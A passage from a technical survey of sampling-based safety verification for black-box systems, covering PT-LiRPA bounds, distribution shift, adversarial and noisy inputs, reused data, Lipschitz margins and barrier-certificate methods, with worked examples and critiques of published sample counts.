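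PT-LiRPA replaces the guaranteed range of every neuron with a sampled one, then computes linear bounds in the usual way. In the example, the network's true minimum output is −33.0. CROWN, a standard verifier that computes linear bounds, gives a lower bound of −42.0, and using sampled ranges raises it to −34.4.

Sampled ranges tend to be slightly too narrow, so the bounds can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues first apply the tolerance-limit formula used in ε-ProVe to each neuron. They conclude that, with a chosen confidence, the final bounds hold on at least a chosen share of the box, which is again a PAC guarantee.

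The method extends each neuron's range beyond the sampled extremes to cover every input in the box. Extreme value theory gives the size of the extension, using the spacing of the most extreme samples to predict how far the distribution reaches. If M is the number of neurons and p is the permitted chance of error at each end of a range, the bounds should hold everywhere in the box with probability at least 1 − 2Mp.

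This stronger guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution and estimates the details from the sample. In the example, the extension moves the limit from 19.91 to 19.92, which is still below the true maximum of 20.

With 350,000 samples and ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified average radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. For one MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius rose from 0.031 to 0.067 of the brightness range. Combined with newer verifiers, PT-LiRPA increased the certified radius by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. On one CIFAR-10 network, another statistical method, randomized smoothing, certified a larger radius than PT-LiRPA (0.0063 compared with 0.0047). Randomized smoothing certifies a version of the classifier that averages its answers over noisy copies of the image.

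Marzari and colleagues state an overall confidence of at least 99 percent for these radii. For a network with 1,024 neurons, that requires p to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. But in a separate test on one of the MNIST networks, the bounds became looser than those of an ordinary verifier once p fell below 0.005. These results are hard to reconcile, so the larger radii may have 99 percent confidence only for each neuron's range, not for the network as a whole.

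## Distribution shift, attackers, noise and reused data

The 2019 guarantee by Xue and colleagues assumes that the samples are independent and come from a single distribution, that the scores are exact, that the system stays the same after testing, and that the tester fixes the program before seeing the data. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice. Most failures have a repair, which usually requires extra runs or a wider margin.

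### Inputs in use that differ from the samples

Suppose the tester samples inputs from a distribution with density p, but the inputs in use have density q. If q(x) ≤ r·p(x) at every input x, then no set of inputs is more than r times as probable in use as it was in sampling. So if the inputs that are certified but unsafe have probability at most ε in sampling, they have probability at most rε in use.

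For example, 90 percent of the tank's starts might be spread evenly over a hot corner that fills 1 percent of the rectangle, with the rest spread evenly over the whole rectangle. The density in the corner is then 90.1 times the uniform density, so a bound of 1 percent rises to about 90 percent, which is useless. Restoring the 1 percent bound takes about 192,000 uniform runs, compared with 2,126 if the tester draws starts from the distribution in use.

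The tester doesn't need to know q exactly, because one value of r covers every distribution within the limit. If a share η of the inputs in use falls where the limit fails, the bound becomes rε + η. An operator who picks starts evenly from A has r = 1/P(A), which gives, as a special case, the bound ε/P(A) on the unsafe share of the certified set.

With recorded data, the tester can thin the records to match the new distribution. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this for classifiers by rejection sampling. It keeps each record with probability equal to the ratio q(x)/p(x) divided by an upper bound b on that ratio. The kept records behave like independent draws from the new distribution, but thinning keeps only one record in b on average. With b = 5, the tank needs about 10,600 records to end up with 2,126. Dividing ε by five instead would take about as many records and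 would cover every distribution with r ≤ 5, but after thinning, the fitted model no longer has to cover rare records that matter little in use.

Such corrections can also shrink the set of cases a system handles. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer some requests and decline others. When 30 percent of requests were outside the system's scope, only 75.3 percent of the answers given under an outdated policy were correct. Reweighting the data with the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests.

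If the system meets inputs that the tester could not have drawn, such as a heat load of 11 kilowatts, no r exists and the theorem gives no bound. The failure rate may still rise only gradually. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrated robot controllers to keep violations below 5 percent. The median rate was 2.7 percent under the original conditions and at most 4.4 percent under three moderate shifts, such as a change of objects. When a parameter σ left its calibrated range, the rate rose to 5.4 percent at σ = 0.21, 8.7 percent at 0.25 and 11.2 percent at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a wider range than expected in use, for example up to σ = 0.20 if σ should stay below 0.15.

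### Why the uniform distribution is not neutral

Most of the papers on black-box safety sample uniformly, which Wu and colleagues defend as a way to measure volume. Uniform sampling is sensible for comparing the sizes of two sets, especially before anyone knows how the system will be used. But an operator who wants a failure rate still needs the ratio r, which can be very large in high dimensions. If a system with 12 state variables spends its time evenly in the middle half of each variable's range, r is 2¹², or 4,096. Bounding the failure rate in use at 1 percent then requires ε to be about 0.0000024.

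Volume also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. Suppose the tank has an electric heater, whose power grows with the square of the voltage. The lowest 1 percent of powers then corresponds to the lowest 10 percent of voltages, so an error of 1 percent under uniform powers could be an error of 10 percent under uniform voltages. In the other direction, r is 2, so an error of 1 percent becomes at most 2 percent. Both distributions are uniform, and neither treats the inputs more equally than the other.

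### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can put all the probability on a single unsafe input, so no finite r applies. If the certified set contains one unsafe input that the attacker can find, the attack succeeds every time, regardless of ε.

Random tests provide little evidence about whether such inputs exist. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) shows that detecting a violation region of probability ν takes on the order of 1/ν random samples. If one input in a million is unsafe, 2,126 random runs have a 99.8 percent chance of missing every unsafe input. The paper's method therefore steers samples toward the violation region, as an attacker does.

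In the earlier example of a classifier with 784 pixels and an affine gap, the chance of drawing a mislabeled image at random from a box of radius 10 is below 10⁻⁶⁹ by Hoeffding's inequality, so no feasible number of random tests would find one. But an attacker who can see the gap needs only 785 runs to measure the effects of all the pixels. The attacker can then make every pixel ten levels lighter, which raises the gap from −10 to 5.68 and changes the label.

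Real networks behave in a similar way, as the difference between PROVERO's radii and those of the gradient attack showed on MNIST.

One repair is for the system to add randomness that the attacker cannot control. Suppose the tank's controller shifts every requested start at random by up to 5 °C and 1 kilowatt in either direction, then checks the shifted start against the certified set. The possible starts after each request fill a box of 10 °C by 2 kilowatts, which is 4 percent of the rectangle, so r is at most 25 whatever the attacker requests. About 53,000 runs reduce ε to 0.0004, which limits the attacker's success rate to at most 1 percent, even if the attacker knows the certified set. This works only for systems that have few inputs and tolerate the shifts. With 784 pixels as inputs, noise over half of each pixel's range gives r = 2⁷⁸⁴.

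### Noisy measurements

Xue and colleagues (2020) assume that inputs and sensor readings contain no noise. They concede that this "may be too ideal in practice" and leave noise to future work.

If a measured score is never more than ν below the true one, then a true score above w(x) + ξ + ν produces a measured score above w(x) + ξ, and the theorem bounds the probability of that by ε. The tester can therefore certify the inputs where w(x) + ξ + ν ≤ 0 and keep the original guarantee. For a thermometer accurate to half a degree, ν is 0.5.

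Adding ν to the fitted margin can count the noise twice. In the x⁴ example, errors spread between −0.05 and 0.05 raise the fitted margin from 0.125 to 0.175 when there are many samples. With ν = 0.05 added as well, the certified set shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.5 to |x| ≤ 0.387. Adding ν is still necessary if the instrument might always read low, because a constant error doesn't widen the fitted margin.

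Unbounded noise, such as a normally distributed error, has no ν. But if the error is drawn afresh in each run, the tester can use a weaker fact about it. Suppose that for every input, the measured score is at most a below the true score with probability at least θ. An input whose true score exceeds w + ξ + a then produces a violation with probability at least θ. Since all violations together have probability at most ε,

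P( s(x) > w(x) + ξ + a ) ≤ ε/θ.

If the error is as likely to be positive as negative, the tester can take a = 0 and θ = 1/2. The ordinary certified set then remains valid at an error level of 2ε. In the x⁴ example, this certifies |x| ≤ 0.447. For normal errors in the tank's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, adding a = 0.5 gives θ = 0.84 and lowers the bound from 2 percent to 1.19 percent.

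The drawback is a wider fitted margin, because the model has to stay above every measured score and the largest of 2,126 such errors averages about 1.7 °C. Discarding a few of the worst readings, with the correction described earlier, can reduce this effect.

Errors in the input need different treatment. If the tank's true starting temperature differs at random from the dial setting, the tester can treat the setting as the input and the difference as a disturbance. The guarantee then applies to dial settings, provided the dial is as inaccurate in use as it was in testing.

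### Samples that depend on one another

When runs are expensive, testers may prefer to choose new runs based on earlier results. Chakrabarty, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) do this in *Active Learning for Estimating Reachable Sets for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. They train a classifier to separate the starting states that lead to a desired set from those that don't, then label a new batch of states where the classifier is most uncertain and train it again.

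This concentrates the samples near the boundary, but they no longer come independently from one distribution. The method may never sample a faulty strip deep inside the apparently safe region. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that methods choosing samples this way often "cannot rigorously certify the quality" of their results.

The tester can still combine active learning with the scenario theorem by choosing all the active runs before drawing the random sample. The active runs then act as fixed constraints, like the limits on the coefficients. They help shape the model without adding support constraints, but only the random runs count toward N. Alternatively, the tester can use the active runs as the pilot sample in the two-step fit.

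Importance sampling, which draws more runs from the parts of the region that matter most, keeps the samples independent but changes their distribution. Suppose the tester tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between sampling uniformly from the whole rectangle and sampling uniformly from a hot corner that fills a tenth of it. The uniform density on the rectangle is at most twice the density of this mixture, so if certified but unsafe inputs have probability at most 1 percent under the mixture, they fill at most 2 percent of the rectangle. This bound is looser than the 1 percent that uniform sampling would give, but the bound for the corner is tighter, at 1.8 percent of its area instead of 10 percent.

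Taking many samples from one run causes a different problem. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that such samples are neither independent nor exchangeable, so their order matters. For example, a thousand thermometer readings from one hour may all reflect the same starting conditions and weather. The safest fix is to count the whole run as one case and score it by its worst moment.

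If only one long run is available, the tester needs to know how quickly the dependence between states fades as the time between them grows. For a black box, this mixing rate is usually unknown. If the process is mixing, meaning that states far apart in time are nearly independent, the tester can keep widely spaced samples and add the remaining dependence to β. Suppose the dependence, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, halves every ten steps. For 2,126 samples, a spacing of about 310 steps keeps the added chance of failure near 10⁻⁶, so the run needs about 660,000 steps. The guarantee also requires the process to have settled into a steady pattern, and it applies to the distribution of states visited in that pattern, not to the uniform distribution.

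### A system that changes after testing

A software update or an aging heater can change the score of an input without changing how often that input occurs. The ratio q/p is then 1 everywhere, so reweighting has no effect. If an engineer can show that no score rises by more than Δ, adding Δ to the margin restores the guarantee. If the scores change on at most a share η of the region, the joint bound becomes ε + η. Without either limit on the change, the tester has to run new tests on the changed system.

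*Available Guardrails* tested recalibration with fresh labels after a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes. After a 5 percent shift, recalibration brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3 percent but roughly halved the number of requests answered. After a 10 percent shift, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring with 2,000 test requests detected a 2.5 percent shift only 11.3 percent of the time.

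A replacement system needs its own tests even if it seems similar to the old one. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* repeated its calibration on a second robot-control model and, for most tasks, found thresholds within 15 percent of the first model's. It still recommends calibrating each model separately.

### Trying several templates on the same data

A tester who fits several templates and keeps the one with the largest certified set needs the same kind of correction as one who chooses among candidate sets after testing them. If each of K fits has confidence 1 − β/K, the chance that any of the K bounds is wrong is at most β, so the tester can keep any of the templates with confidence at least 1 − β in its bound.

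The correction adds relatively few samples because, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) also notes, tightening the confidence level does not require many more. Under the simple rule, K templates require (2/ε) ln K extra samples. For K = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 921 samples, which raises the tank's requirement from 3,564 to 4,485. With the exact binomial tail, the increase is 521, from 2,126 to 2,647. If the templates differ in size, the largest one determines N.

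The tester uses only one of the models and so doesn't have to divide the error level ε. Someone who certifies every input that any of the 100 models classifies as safe would also have to add up the models' errors.

The tester must fix the list of templates before seeing the data. The list can be infinite, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, if the k-th attempt uses β/(k(k + 1)), because these shares add up to β. The hundredth attempt then needs about 1,844 extra samples under the simple rule. If the tester studies the errors of one fit and invents a new feature to remove them, the resulting template was not on the list and needs fresh runs.

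### Sharing confidence between stages

The same accounting applies when a method solves several programs in sequence. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs* (Kariotoglou, Margellos and Lygeros, 2014) compares two ways to do this. In the first, each stage gets fresh samples and its own ε and β, which must sum across stages to the overall ε and β. In the second, all the stages use the same samples, but there must be enough of them for the unknowns of all the stages combined. Reuse is valid here because the tester counts every sample that could have influenced any stage.

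In an example from Kariotoglou and colleagues, a simulated vehicle is steered to a target in three steps while it avoids an obstacle. The three programs have 200, 150 and 100 unknowns. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the simple rule requires 92,764 samples if the stages share them. If each stage uses fresh samples and ε and β are split equally among the stages, the total rises to 296,847. They also show how to find a better split by convex optimization, but here the best division of ε saves less than 2 percent of the samples.

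Wu and colleagues argue that some published methods neglect this accounting. In a footnote to their December 2025 paper, they write that the method in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) reuses one confidence parameter β over several stages of inference, so the chance that at least one stage fails could exceed β. They suggest using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so a tester can check them after each new observation.

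The principle is correct, but Nazeri and colleagues do divide the error budget. Their method cuts the state space into regions and uses noise samples to estimate the probability of moving from one region to another under each action. Each estimate is an interval that is wrong with probability at most β. To get their overall guarantee, they subtract β once for every combination of starting region, action and next region. In their experiments, they split a total error of 0.05 over all the transitions. If all the intervals are correct, they stay correct however many steps the system takes, so a longer run doesn't use more of the budget.

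Dividing the 0.05 error probability among the intervals makes each one wider. With a million transitions, each interval is allowed an error probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁸. For a transition probability near one half and 10,000 noise samples, the interval then extends about 2.7 percentage points to either side, compared with 1 point if each interval were allowed the full 0.05.

Wu and colleagues raise a related concern about several papers on barrier certificates by Salamati, Zamani and others. These papers use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the gap between a sample average and the true mean. The inequality holds for a function chosen before the data arrive, but the program selects the barrier partly for its good averages on those same data. Wu and colleagues say that applying the inequality to a fitted barrier needs additional justification, such as a bound that covers every function the program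 could have selected. Evaluating the finished barrier on fresh samples would also avoid the problem.

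## From almost all inputs to all inputs

A certified set can contain unsafe inputs because a random sample may miss a small part of the region where the score is high. If the tester knows a limit on how fast the score can change, they know that any input with a high score has neighbors with high scores, and that a large enough group of these neighbors would violate the bound ε. The tester can then widen the margin until the set contains no unsafe inputs.

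The limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function e has Lipschitz constant L if |e(x) − e(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. With this distance, the points within a given distance of x form a cube.

### From a rare error to a small one

Let e(x) = s(x) − w(x) − ξ be the amount by which the score exceeds the model plus its margin. The scenario theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that e is positive on at most a fraction ε of the region. If e has Lipschitz constant L and e(x₀) = v > 0 at some input x₀, then e is positive at every input closer to x₀ than v/L.

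These inputs fill a cube around x₀, though part of the cube may stick out of the region. In the worst case x₀ is a corner of the region, and what remains inside is a cube with side v/L. If the region is a box with side length a and the inputs are uniform, this smaller cube has probability (v/(La))ⁿ. Every input in it violates a constraint, so its probability cannot exceed ε. Hence

v ≤ L·a·ε^(1/n).

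The tester adds this amount to the margin and certifies x only if w(x) + ξ + L·a·ε^(1/n) ≤ 0. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, every certified input is safe.

In the x⁴ example, e(x) tends to x⁴ − x² with many samples. Its slope, 4x³ − 2x, is steepest at the ends of the interval, where its absolute value is 2. With L = 2, a = 2, n = 1 and ε = 0.01, the extra margin is 0.04. The certified set shrinks from |x| ≤ 0.5 to |x| ≤ 0.458, and confidence stays at 1 − β. Inputs away from the ends need only half that margin, because the whole cube around them lies inside the region. With a margin of 0.02, the certified set is |x| ≤ 0.48.

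A tester who doesn't know the formula for the score would have to find L by adding limits on two slopes. The slope of the fitted model is easy to compute and is at most 2. If the tester knows only that the slope of the score is at most 4, then L is 2 + 4 = 6, the extra margin is 0.12, and the set shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.36.

The same inequality limits how badly a certified input can fail, which ε alone does not. Suppose the tank's inputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and L is 20 °C. With n = 2 and ε = 0.01, the extra margin is 2 °C. An operator can either apply this margin and lose some of the certified starts, or keep the original certified set, knowing that no start in it takes the contents above 82 °C.

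*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) proves a more general version. It replaces the uniform distribution with any distribution that gives each ball of radius r a probability of at least g(r), and the extra margin becomes L·g⁻¹(ε). It also shows why random samples need some extra margin for a constraint to hold everywhere. One example is finding the largest number that is no greater than any d between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, but the sampled program returns the smallest d drawn. With probability 1 this is positive and so breaks the constraints for smaller d, however many samples the tester draws.

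### The cost in dimension

The factor ε^(1/n) is small for one input, but it approaches 1 as inputs are added. With ten inputs and ε = 0.01 it is 0.63, so the extra margin is 63 percent of the most that the error could change along one side of the box. A margin this large usually leaves nothing certified. Reducing the factor to 0.01 with ten inputs would require ε = 10⁻²⁰.

The table gives the number of runs needed for a factor of 0.01. The random-run counts use the simple rule for an affine template with β = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the size of an evenly spaced grid that achieves the same extra margin.

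| Inputs n | ε^(1/n) at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a factor of 0.01 | Random runs | Grid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻² | 3,364 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10⁻⁴ | 356,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 10⁻⁶ | 38 million | 125,000 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 313 million |
| 10 | 0.63 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million runs per second, the random runs for ten inputs would take more than 160 million years.

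The grid needs fewer runs in every row, and its guarantee has no β. With 50 points per side, every input is within a hundredth of the side length from its nearest grid point, so the error at any input is at most 0.01·L·a above the error at that point. Once L is known, a grid is therefore a more efficient way to reach a guarantee for all inputs than the scenario theorem. Random runs may already exist as records, though, and the ordinary PAC bound still holds for them if L turns out to be wrong, whereas a grid without a valid L gives no guarantee for the inputs between its points.

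However the points are arranged, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the dimension n. Each run covers a cube with at most 0.02ⁿ of the box's volume, so covering the box takes at least 50ⁿ runs. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also note that the required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension, and they think this is inherent in the problem.

The relevant dimension, n, is the number of quantities that vary from case to case. In one of their examples, a filter with 55 coefficients has to detect an intrusion into the control system of a power network. Each random case is a pattern of electrical load over four seconds, but all the patterns come from a formula with a single random parameter, so n is effectively 1. They needed 22,618 patterns to bring the extra margin down to 0.0005 at 99 percent confidence.

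### Barrier certificates that hold at every state

Closing the last gap matters most for systems that run over time, because a run can drift into the few states where a one-step guarantee fails. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use a Lipschitz constant to get a guarantee over H steps for a system whose equations and noise are both unknown. They look for a non-negative function B of the state with these properties:

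- B is at most 1 at every initial state.
- B is at least λ at every unsafe state, where λ > 1.
- From every state, the average of B after one step is at most c higher than before.

A run starts with B at or below 1, and the average of B can rise by at most cH over H steps. The run can become unsafe only if B reaches λ. The probability that B reaches λ within those H steps is at most (1 + cH)/λ, by a version of Markov's inequality for whole runs.

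The scenario program minimizes K, the largest amount by which any of the conditions fails at the sampled states. If K is negative, all the conditions hold at those states with some slack. If K plus the margin from the Lipschitz argument is at most zero, the conditions hold at every state.

The method needs many samples even for two state variables. Salamati and Zamani (2022), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, tried to reduce the number with the wait-and-judge bound. Their example has two connected water tanks with levels between 1 and 10 meters. The levels start near 2 meters, and a state is unsafe if both levels are at 9 meters or more. For a quadratic B and L = 11.03, the 2021 method needed 1,337,297 sampled states and about two hours of computing, while the 2022 method needed 70,000 states and less than 30 seconds. Both gave 99 percent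 confidence that the tanks stay safe for five steps with probability at least 0.90.

The conclusion is surely true, since the levels barely pass 3 meters in five steps, but the 70,000 states do not prove it. Salamati and Zamani report a violation bound of 0.000067. A program with nine unknowns, like theirs, can have an average violation of 9/70,001, or about 0.00013, so a bound with 99 percent confidence cannot be half of that. Solving their equation gives a bound of about 0.00036. The extra margin is then 0.21, but K was only −0.1065. Meeting their condition would have taken about 270,000 states.

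The condition also leaves out the width of the region. It uses L·ε^(1/n), which is about right for a box with sides of length 1, but the region here is 9 meters wide. Including the width makes the extra margin roughly ten times larger and raises the required sample to about 28 million states. The figure of 1,337,297 also matches the formula without the width.

The wait-and-judge bound does not explain the apparent saving either. The 2021 method used a target of 0.04 for the extra margin, although K allowed about 0.1. A target of 0.1 would have reduced its sample to about 214,000, fewer than the 270,000 that the wait-and-judge bound requires.

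A second variant, in Salamati and Zamani's *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, works in rounds. Each round fits B to 70,000 states and tests it on 1,017,100 new ones, and the procedure stops when few enough of the new states break the conditions. In the two-tank example it stopped after five rounds, compared with an expected 636, and took 22 seconds. Salamati and Zamani compare their 70,000 states with the earlier 1,337,297, but the five rounds used about 5.4 million in all. The method uses more states but saves solver time, because checking a condition is much faster than optimizing over it. This is worthwhile with a fast simulator but not with a physical plant. The method's condition also omits the width of the region.

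### Averages over noise

The third condition on B involves an average over noise, and the tester can only estimate that average. For each sampled state, Salamati and Zamani simulate 400 random next steps, average B over them and add an allowance of 0.05. The 70,000 states therefore require 28 million simulated steps.

The number 400 comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance of B after one step is at most 0.001, the chance that an average of 400 draws is off by more than 0.05 is at most 0.001. As Wu and colleagues point out, this bound doesn't automatically hold for a B fitted to the same draws. It also applies to only one state at a time, so across 70,000 states it allows an expected 70 wrong averages.

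In this example, the gap is probably only in the proof. The standard deviation of an average of 400 draws is at most 0.0016, so the allowance of 0.05 is more than 30 standard deviations. With Gaussian noise, an error that large is almost impossible.

A proof could use the fact that B is a weighted sum of a few fixed terms, such as the square of the first level. If the average of each term is accurate at every sampled state, then the average of every B the program could choose is also accurate, up to a factor that depends on the limits on the coefficients. With Chebyshev's inequality, the number of draws needed would grow in proportion to the number of averages. For noise with known, light tails, sharper inequalities make it grow only with the logarithm of the number of averages.

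The objection concerns the noise averages alone. For a deterministic system there is nothing to average, and the Lipschitz argument is unaffected.

### Grids and samples placed where they are needed

Grid methods don't use the scenario theorem. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues used one to show that a Van der Pol oscillator settles to its resting point from any nearby starting state. They ran the system from 9 million starting states, on a 3,000 by 3,000 grid over its two state variables.

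Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, needed 488. Like Zhou and colleagues, they look for a Lyapunov function V, which is positive away from the resting point and falls along every motion. If y is the velocity observed at a sampled state x̄, then V falls at a nearby state x whenever

∇V(x)·y + ‖∇V(x)‖·L·‖x − x̄‖ < 0,

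where ∇V is the gradient of V and distances are now ordinary Euclidean ones. The first term estimates the rate of change of V at x from the velocity at x̄, and the second bounds the error in that estimate.

Their algorithm divides the region into triangles with sampled states at the corners. An automated solver searches each triangle for a state where none of the corners proves that V falls. If it finds one, the algorithm runs the system from that state. If V rises, the algorithm looks for another V. Otherwise, it uses the new sample to split the triangle into smaller ones. Samples therefore collect where V falls slowly. In the oscillator example, the widths of the final triangles ranged from 0.02 to 0.58, whereas the grid had a spacing of 0.001 everywhere.

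The idea carries over to safety scores. A run that scores −v proves that every input within v/L of it is safe, so a tester needs few runs where the system is very safe and many near the limit. A local L helps even more. In the x⁴ example, the slope of the score is at most 0.5 between −0.5 and 0.5, so a single run at x = 0, which scores −0.25, proves that the whole interval |x| ≤ 0.5 is safe. The scenario program certified the same interval with 2,126 runs and could not rule out exceptions.

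The savings shrink as the region grows. For another system with two state variables, Hsieh and colleagues needed 96 samples within a radius of 1 and 116,843 within a radius of 5. Within a radius of 10, the algorithm passed its limit of 500,000 samples without finding an answer. The method also assumes that the tester can start the system in any state, which may be difficult or impossible outside a simulator.

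### Where the constant comes from

All these guarantees depend on L being correct. Sometimes L can be derived from physics. If heat in the tank only flowed passively, starting one degree hotter could raise the peak by at most one degree. This reasoning fails when a controller switches the cooling on and off. A software fault that overheats the tank only at 50.05 °C makes the score jump, so no finite L exists. Assuming an L for a black box therefore means assuming that it has no such faults.

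A valid L can also be too large to use. In one of Hsieh and colleagues' tests, a neural network balances a pendulum and reacts so sharply that L is on the order of 10,000. After 78,182 samples, the algorithm could not prove that its V was a Lyapunov function, although a check that used the system's equations confirmed that it was.

For the two water tanks, L depends partly on a limit that Salamati and Zamani chose for the coefficients of B and partly on how strongly the next state depends on the present one. They could work out the second part because they had the equations of the simulated tanks. A tester with real tanks and no equations would need another way to find it.

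The obvious way to get L is from the data, by computing the slope |s(x_i) − s(x_j)| / ‖x_i − x_j‖ for every pair of runs and taking the largest. This estimate can never exceed the true constant and usually falls short of it, so the extra margin comes out too small. For a smooth score, the shortfall may be slight, and a safety factor of two may cover it. For a score with a narrow spike, the tester needs the estimate but can't rely on it, because if the runs miss a narrow faulty strip, none of the slopes reveals it.

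Hsieh and colleagues suggest adding an existing method for learning Lipschitz constants to their algorithm, and note that recent work bounds the number of samples this takes. Any such bound requires a further assumption, for instance that the slope itself changes slowly, because otherwise the function could spike between samples, however many are taken. If the estimate is valid with probability 1 − β′, the confidence that the set contains no unsafe input falls from 1 − β to 1 − β − β′.
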